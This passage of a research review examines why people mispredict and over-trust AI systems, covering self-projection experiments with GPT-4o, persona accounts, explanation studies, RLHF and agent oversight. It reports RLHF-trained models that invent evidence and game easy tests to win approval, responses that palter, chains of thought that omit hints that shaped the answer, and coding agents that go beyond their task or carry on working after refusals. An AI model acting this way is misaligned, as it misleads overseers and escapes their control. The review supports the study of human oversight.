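Here ρ is the strength of self-projection, from 0 to 1. The last bracket is the AI's bias, meaning how far its choice differs from the human average, and *r* is the share of that bias that the person recognizes. Someone with *r* = 0 expects the AI to choose like an average person.

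Suppose the agent faces 100 pairs of records that might or might not be duplicates. How many to merge depends partly on whether one minds a wrong merge more than a leftover duplicate. The company's staff would merge 50 on average, the overseer would merge 30, and the agent merges 70. If self-projection is 0.5 and recognition of the AI's bias is 0.25, the overseer expects:

(0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × 50) + 0.25 × (70 − 50) = 15 + 25 + 5 = 45

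The overseer therefore expects 25 fewer merges than the agent makes. They would have expected 60 with self-projection alone and 55 with anthropomorphic projection alone. A less cautious colleague who would merge 70 pairs expects 65, which is nearly right only because that colleague happens to resemble the agent. In the overseer's expectation, the formula gives half the weight to their own choice, a quarter to what people in general would do, and only a quarter to what the agent does.

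To estimate these quantities, the researchers recruited 300 US adults online in January 2025. Participants made nine decisions for real money, involving gambling, waiting for a larger payment, giving money to a stranger, and playing two strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. They didn't know the chatbot was GPT-4o.

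| Problem | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | *r* | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens to bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens to give away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The same, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
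| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0–100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In all nine problems that people had also answered themselves, their average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o chose. They recognized between 8% and 20% of its bias. Their predictions also tended to follow their own choices, with self-projection ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. On the first bet, for example, someone who staked 10 tokens more than another participant expected the AI to stake about 3.7 more.

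Participants might have just repeated their own answers from memory, so the researchers included a problem none of them had answered before, which asked how many of 200 tokens to give away. People who had been generous in the other giving problems expected the AI to be generous here too. The amounts they had gambled predicted this expectation far less well. Participants seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, onto the AI, and not just a remembered number.

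The formula doesn't show why people do this. Someone who thinks 60 tokens is the best bet may expect a capable AI to find it too. That would be a reasonable guess from limited information rather than a confusion of the AI with oneself, but it would produce the same correlation and wrong prediction.

People also project themselves onto other people. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict what other participants would choose. Self-projection onto the AI was about 87% as strong as onto people, but predictions about people were considerably more accurate. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in age and other respects. It suggests that people apply to AI systems a habit they already have with other people, where it misleads them less because humans resemble one another more.

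Neither participants who used generative AI at least two days a week nor those who paid for a subscription predicted GPT-4o more accurately than the rest. There was also no good evidence that regular users projected themselves less. However, these people had chosen how much to use AI, and probably few had watched a chatbot make this kind of decision thousands of times. The finding is evidence against the idea that everyday use corrects the error, but not against training with feedback. The 11% of participants who had copied text from the page did predict more accurately, with errors about 15% smaller, but some of them may have asked a chatbot.

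The estimates for *r* apply only to GPT-4o, now an old model, under instructions to answer with a number without reasoning first. When the researchers compared the predictions with three other models of the time, a few were closer to the AI's choice than to people's. Self-projection should last longer, because it doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. Overseers who differ from one another can't all be right if they each project themselves onto the same agent.

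He, Shorrer and Xia also show mathematically that a better AI can leave such a person worse off. Suppose studying each case would take too much effort, so an overseer must either follow a simple rule that is typically off by 10 or hand the decisions to an AI. The overseer expects only a quarter of the AI's actual error. If the AI is typically off by 50, the overseer expects 12.5 and keeps the rule. If an improved version is off by 30, the overseer expects 7.5 and hands over the decisions, so the typical error rises from 10 to 30.

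### "It only predicts the next word"

Lin describes both the anthropomorphic error and deflationary slogans such as "just autocomplete" as folk theories that mistake one real feature of the system for the whole. An overseer trying to avoid anthropomorphism might stop expecting anything person-like. They could reason that a language model only predicts the next word, that its training text came from millions of people with different characters, and that it therefore has no stable dispositions of its own.

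The argument confuses how developers first train a model with how the finished system behaves. Lin stresses that the further training that turns a language model into an assistant changes the same internal numbers as the first training, rather than adding a removable filter over a neutral core. The system still produces one word at a time, but it can favour some kinds of response over others, just as a loaded die favours sixes.

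In He, Shorrer and Xia's data, GPT-4o chose consistently across similar problems, which would be unexpected if it had no stable dispositions. On average it gave away 49% of 100 tokens, 48% of 200 and 48% of 300. Its average gift rose to 64% when the recipient would get double the amount given, and fell to 39% when the recipient would get half. People gave between 27% and 29% whatever the recipient got. Someone who had seen a few of GPT-4o's gifts could have predicted the others better than most participants did.

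A disposition in this sense is only a regularity, and it may hold only under certain conditions. Freire and colleagues note that the values language models express can vary greatly with a prompt's wording. But denying that there are any regularities also causes problems. If the employee attributes every bad merge to chance, they will spread their checks evenly across the log and never look for what the bad merges have in common.

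### Predicting the agent as a character

If an AI system has regular dispositions, describing it in human terms might be the most convenient way to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. As Freire and colleagues explain, it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its computations. The prediction can succeed whether or not the program wants anything.

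Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot's dialogue as role-play. On this view, the system produces what a character would say, and a sentence such as "I'm worried about these records" is something the character says. This lets people use what they know about characters without concluding that anyone is worried.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hypothesize that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. They recommend reasoning about AI systems in human terms to predict what the Assistant will do.

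The best evidence for their view is that it predicts how the effects of training spread. As Envisioning's *Persona selection model* describes, training a model to write insecure code can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated requests. We would not expect this if training only taught separate skills, but it makes sense if the training has strengthened a malicious character, because someone who slips security holes into other people's code probably has other bad traits. The view also fits the finding, reported in *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), that the effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for harmful code, since writing it then shows only that the character does what people ask.

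This differs from the mistake that He, Shorrer and Xia measured. Their participants predicted the AI from themselves and from people in general, whereas the persona account requires evidence about one particular character. Even with that evidence, predictions can fail. GPT-4o's gifts suggest a generous character, but it cooperated only 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. No familiar kind of person fits both results. A generous character would surely cooperate, and one loyal to the user might well refuse to cooperate but would hardly give half of the user's money to a stranger.

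One reason may be that developers haven't fully worked out the character. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that most companies list the behaviour they want, such as being cheerful and refusing to embarrass the company, and leave the model to infer what sort of person would act like that. Envisioning adds that Marks and colleagues leave open how completely their account explains AI behaviour and whether it will still apply as training methods change.

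A character can also say things that are false of the system producing its words. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a message in which Claude promised to bring staff their snacks, dressed in a blazer and tie. The persona account explains the message, since a friendly shopkeeper might well promise this, but it would be a poor way to predict whether any snacks would arrive. Similarly, a considerate assistant would write "I'll remember that" whether or not the software saves anything.

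Dennett's stance works when one can interpret a system's behaviour as sensibly pursuing some goal, as with a chess program that plays well. But many of the errors an overseer has to catch aren't sensible from any point of view. When the agent merges a father's record with his son's, asking what a careful clerk would want gives the wrong prediction, and asking what a careless one would want doesn't help much either. The employee would do better to check what the two records contain and whether anything in the text distinguishes the men.

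## When explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

Suppose the vendor of the database agent responds to complaints by adding a reason to every merge. The entry for the father and son now reads: "Merged because the name, address and phone number all match, which indicates a single customer." The employee finds this sensible and moves on to the next entry, even though the merge is still wrong.

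### Faithful and plausible explanations

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, while a plausible one convinces the reader. An explanation can be either without being the other. If the agent had really merged the two records because they were adjacent in the file, its note about matching phone numbers would be plausible but unfaithful. A note that read "Merged because the records were adjacent" would be faithful but absurd, and far more useful, because the employee would see at once that something was wrong.

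The way a language model generates text does not ensure that its explanation describes the computation behind its answer, even when a user asks how it reached that answer. It is usually safer to treat such text as a justification, meaning an argument that the answer is right. A justification can state true facts about the world but misdescribe how the system reached its answer. That may be enough for an employee checking a single merge, since matching phone numbers are evidence whether or not the agent used them. But an employee who wants to predict the agent's next thousand merges needs a faithful explanation.

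Even a faithful explanation may cover only one output. Researchers call this a local explanation, while a global one describes how the whole system behaves. The agent's note is local, so it does not show what the agent would have done if the birth dates had differed.

People often miss what an explanation leaves open. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 online participants explanations of two simple models whose workings were fully visible, so the explanations were certain to be faithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another that it left open. For instance, a counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected borrower that another $5,000 of income would have secured the loan, which leaves open whether income matters more than other facts.

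Participants were better at recognising what an explanation supported than at noticing what it left open. The types of explanation they understood most easily, such as a ranking of the facts that mattered, also led them most often to unsupported conclusions. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised an explanation's limits. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, the lenders similarly built general rules from explanations of single loans.

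### A colour-blind system and an empty reason

Sieker and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the AI couldn't do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, they gave the system a greyscale version of the picture, while participants saw it in colour. They kept only questions that the system got right with colour and wrong without it. Eighty people saw just the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. After each item, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was.

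Every rating was higher among people who saw explanations along with the answers than among those who saw only answers. For items without colour, the rating for recognising colours averaged about 2.2 with explanations and 1.7 without. The rating for shapes was about 2.8 with explanations and 2.2 without. If the explanations had exposed the defect, the rating for colour would have been the same or lower with them.

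The explanations hid the defect because the systems guessed at colours they had no information about. When asked whether a picture contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, one system answered wrongly and cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder", apparently taking the colour from the question. Another explanation mentioned green trees, which was a safe guess. The systems had learned from colour pictures with matching explanations, some written by people and some generated from scene data, so they produced explanations that would have suited a colour picture.

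Even the higher ratings were mostly below the middle of the scale, so the participants weren't badly fooled. Some of the increase may also have been justified, because the systems could still detect shapes. The explanations failed to reveal a simple defect in these small research models, but each participant saw some systems that were colour-blind and some that weren't, so nobody could watch one system fail repeatedly. An overseer who worked with a single colour-blind system for a week might well notice the pattern.

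An explanation may raise trust even when it contains almost no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

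Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. One group of ten saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On nearly every question about trust, the typical answer was more favourable in both groups that saw explanations than in the group that saw none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

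With ten people in each group, a difference of four to none could be due to chance. The placebo explanation also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give "the best result". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) asked people whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants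 tended to stick with their own intuitions. Perhaps people can dismiss a poor explanation when they have some basis for judging the answer themselves, as most do with pop songs but few do with calorie calculations.

### What readers learn from a language model's explanation

Readers of a chatbot's answer often have no such basis, so they have to judge the answer by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured how well they do this by asking 301 US participants to each estimate the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini had answered trivia questions.

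The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For the exam questions, this was the probability that the model gave to the answer it chose from A, B, C and D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these numbers.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 for the two exam-taking models and 0.78 for the trivia model, where 0.5 is chance. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers of the exam answers were also too confident overall. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than the rest.

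The amount of overconfidence may differ in other settings. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Current models would answer many more correctly, so a trusting reader would be wrong less often but would still need some way to tell which answers were wrong.

The other 179 participants read explanations whose length and wording the researchers had varied. These were long, short, or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For trivia, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of confidence.

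People gave lower estimates when the model wrote that it wasn't sure, so the researchers asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. To find out, they kept only the existing responses in which the two happened to match. Calibration and AUC both improved in this subset. However, no participant had used a system whose expressions of doubt were reliable. With such a system, people might learn to rely on these expressions more, or they might stop noticing them.

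Better judgments about the model didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Their choices were no more accurate even in the matched selection, because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which answer is better. That recognition may be more useful to an overseer who can consult a specialist or leave two records unmerged.

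A model can also invent reasons for its doubts. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then had the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to write that it wasn't sure, it added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", but carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction. The useful signal in the matched selection was therefore the internal probability that determined the wording, not the reasons the model gave for its doubts.

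### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They recruited 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16 and had each worker judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, had written from the same passages. These were the average results:

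| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The explanations saved people a minute and a half per claim without reducing their overall accuracy. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so apparently nothing prompted them to look more closely.

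ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If people's behaviour stayed the same as the model's accuracy changed, they would judge more claims correctly with its explanations than with the passages whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would judge 84% of claims correctly, compared with 78% for readers of passages. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the explanations, although its staff would still accept about two-thirds of the model's errors.

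Si and colleagues also tried giving people two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. This reduced over-reliance, the tendency to accept wrong outputs, but people were no more accurate than those who read the passages. One difficulty is that a language model will argue for whichever side the user requests. For example, one true claim stated that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already been there, and wrote that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

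### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

Many earlier studies had found that people make better decisions with an AI's help if the AI explains itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in each of these studies, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI, including blind trust, will raise their accuracy.

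For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

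On beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human had chosen the highlighted text or written the arguments. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out.

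Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the words behind its answer improved people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Most people could recognise those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes led them to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also designed explanations that changed with the AI's confidence, highlighting evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the AI's doubtful answers but were no more accurate overall. As with the exam questions, people who rejected the AI's answer still had to know the right one to be accurate.

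Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, which already shows people where to be careful, so these results don't show that explanations are worse than nothing. On these tasks, explanations added little to that display, at least for crowd workers who learned after each item whether they had been right.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, which may not be correct. If the raters can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing error, training will encourage whatever makes errors more convincing.

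*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* suggests two reasons why models may write such confident explanations. The first is that people prefer long, detailed explanations, so RLHF teaches models to write them. The second doesn't depend on human approval. Once a model has written down an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, however uncertain the model was when it chose the answer.

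Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how approval training affects people. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

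Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes for each program. The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved more of their answers, including the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
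|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

People spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, so they hadn't become careless. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model's code was harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of, even when it failed more of the full set than the untrained model's code did.

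A 2026 critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that faults in the set-up caused much of this effect. The reward models scored answers about stories they never received. The language model received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could earn reward only by sounding convincing.

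Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or method as well as on the shortened stories.

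The critique weakens the evidence considerably but doesn't settle the question. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the other two models. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Wen told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full stories either. Wen and colleagues' results are probably best taken as an example of what can happen when graders can't check the answers.

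*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that a model's responses can win more approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a test set called Marketplace, the responses also contained more unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. The study measured the language of the responses, so it doesn't show how many people would have believed them.

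### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits, rather than trusting any answer that comes with an explanation. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort, and many people will accept the answer unchecked. They are likely to check more if the explanation makes checking much easier than the task itself.

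The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted route to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could detect the error by following the route.

On 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On 50-by-50 mazes, which took a long time to solve unaided, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits. Directions in words ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves.

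Making errors more obvious helped further. When the route turned blue after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance is an automatic reaction to explanations.

These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review doesn't save anyone from reading the rest of it, and checking an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question. A route through a maze does make the answer easier to check, because any route to a wrong exit must have a break in it. The route would be just as useful if the AI had found the exit in some other way, so an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help someone check a single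 output. But it must contain something that the reader can verify and that would look wrong if the answer were wrong.

Many explanations by language models don't meet that condition. The story model in Wen and colleagues' experiment supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that a reader with three minutes couldn't easily detect. The Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' study contained real evidence, but they took two and a half times as long to read as ChatGPT's explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong exit came with a visibly broken route, but no developer can guarantee that errors in a paragraph of free text will be as visible.

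The vendor of the database agent could replace the written reasons with a display of the two original records side by side, with every difference highlighted. Ordinary software would copy the text from the database, so the language model couldn't make a bad merge look better. For the father and son, the birth dates 1951 and 1983 would stand out. If each check took five seconds instead of a minute, the employee could check all 1,000 merges in about 83 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours. But if neither record contained a birth date, the two records would look identical, and the employee would approve the merge with more confidence than before.

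## What agents' displayed reasoning and reports lead operators to believe

Much of what an operator learns about an AI agent comes from the agent's own output. Many agents display reasoning while they work, report on their progress and answer questions about what they have done. An operator who reads all of this may feel well informed and still misunderstand the agent. The first research on how people lose track of automated systems was in aviation, where the displays showed pilots too little.

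### Mode errors and automation surprises

Many airliners have a flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing while the pilots supervise. It has many modes, or settings, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. In one aircraft, pilots used the same display to set either how fast or how steeply to descend. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who overlooked the mode could easily select the wrong descent.

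Pilots could also change the mode without meaning to. Before a crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting a new altitude that close to the target switched the system to a mode that ignored the programmed altitude limits and left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

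Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term automation surprise for cases where automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. Crews usually notice from how the aircraft behaves and seldom from the display. For example, they may notice when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the display gives little feedback about what the system is doing or will do next.

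For their 1993 report, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long simulated flight in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown with this kind of automation on regular routes, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Most had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise have pushed the throttles forward again. One of the four who did mention it couldn't explain why it was necessary.

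Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the main display, where the only sign of the failure was that some markings had disappeared.

Sarter and Woods blame both the displays and the pilots' mental models, and argue that each made the other worse, since pilots can't correct a wrong belief if the display doesn't show that it's wrong. But all 20 pilots used the same displays, so the experiment can't show how much a better display would have helped. The pilots also had more trouble in the simulator than earlier surveys had suggested, which led the researchers to suspect that pilots overrated their understanding. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

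These gaps persisted. AeroSafety World (2008) cites a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, who counted about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and altitude in a typical airliner. Some pilots wrongly assumed that every altitude mode took its targets from the programmed flight plan.

### What carries over to AI agents

Two of the three conditions for an automation surprise clearly apply to AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction, and its operator's mental model is bound to have gaps. Coding agents also have modes. Some let the user approve an action either once or for the rest of the session, and a user who means to approve it once but clicks the session option makes a mode error. The agent then takes further actions of that kind without asking, while the user waits to be asked.

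The third condition, weak feedback, applies differently to agents. They can produce far more text than anyone wants to read, but that text is less trustworthy than a cockpit display. A working display gets the aircraft's mode from the flight computer. An agent's statement that "I checked every record" is generated by a language model and can be false even when everything is working normally. Showing operators more of the agent's output is therefore not enough to solve the problem Sarter and Woods found.

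Agents also interpret instructions more freely than a flight computer does. Some of the pilots in the simulator entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did nothing. Users of AI agents are often surprised when an agent does more than they asked.

### How software practitioners follow their agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, studied how professionals understand the agents they use. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used the coding agent Claude Code, and then surveyed 115.

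The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see. In the survey, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes themselves, and 67% said they checked its displayed reasoning or logs. They were much less sure about what they could not see, such as how an agent decides when to ask for permission or what its sub-agents are doing. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

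Of those surveyed, 73% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or non-existent. The survey respondents and interviewees may have differed, but an interview also gives people time to find gaps in their knowledge, much as writing an explanation does. Salerno and colleagues caution that self-rated understanding is usually higher than real understanding.

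The survey asked about permissions and monitoring only if people had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. That left 107 people, who could choose more than one answer to many of the questions:

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skimming permission requests | 34% |
| Approving requests by default | 21% |
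| Stepping in while the agent works | 69% |
| Checking the result once it has finished | 52% |
| Letting it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Sometimes skipping or cutting short their review of its reasoning | 42% |

Practitioners paid closer attention when they thought an action was risky. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, while 98% were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read data. This saves effort, but it depends on their mental model of which actions are dangerous. A read-only request can also be dangerous if the file contains passwords. Most practitioners knew this, and 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

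Attention also declined with familiarity. A third of respondents admitted they had become less careful with requests over time, and about as many watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described generating, testing and shipping the code without reading any of it.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking but kept working. This interviewee felt the agent had worked around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had meant to set.

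Participants reported what they believe they do, and nobody observed them at work. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. This could mean that most requests are harmless or that users hardly read them, and a survey can't show which. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. They didn't test whether participants' beliefs about agents were accurate.

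An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, gives more direct evidence that asking for approval is a weak safeguard. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overstepped its task.

### Novices who didn't notice a failure

Beginners have even less information to judge agents by. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026, first posted in 2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. In hour-long video sessions, they thought aloud while trying to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

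The tasks were simple, and people generally completed them and praised the agents, but 14 of the 31 met at least one error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator typically froze without giving an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Like the pilots who missed the lost signal, users had to infer the failure from something missing.

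Manus kept a detailed log of its steps, but participants found it hard to pick out the important events from so much uniformly formatted text. One participant wondered whether hiding the log would make the agent work faster.

The agents' requests could also be confusing. Operator repeatedly asked people to "take over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand back control, but some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

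Experience would probably correct some of these mistakes, and OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT. Shome and colleagues also chose short, familiar tasks whose results people can judge for themselves. Anyone can see that a holiday plan is missing a hotel, but an operator can't tell at a glance whether an agent has left 30 customer records unread.

### Displayed reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards an answer before giving it. A product may show users all of this text, part of it or a summary. People can easily mistake what they see for a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer.

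*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models mention something that influenced them. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

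Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. An operator who took long, careful-looking reasoning as a sign of openness would have been wrong about these models. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where a reader is least able to notice that the argument doesn't support the answer.

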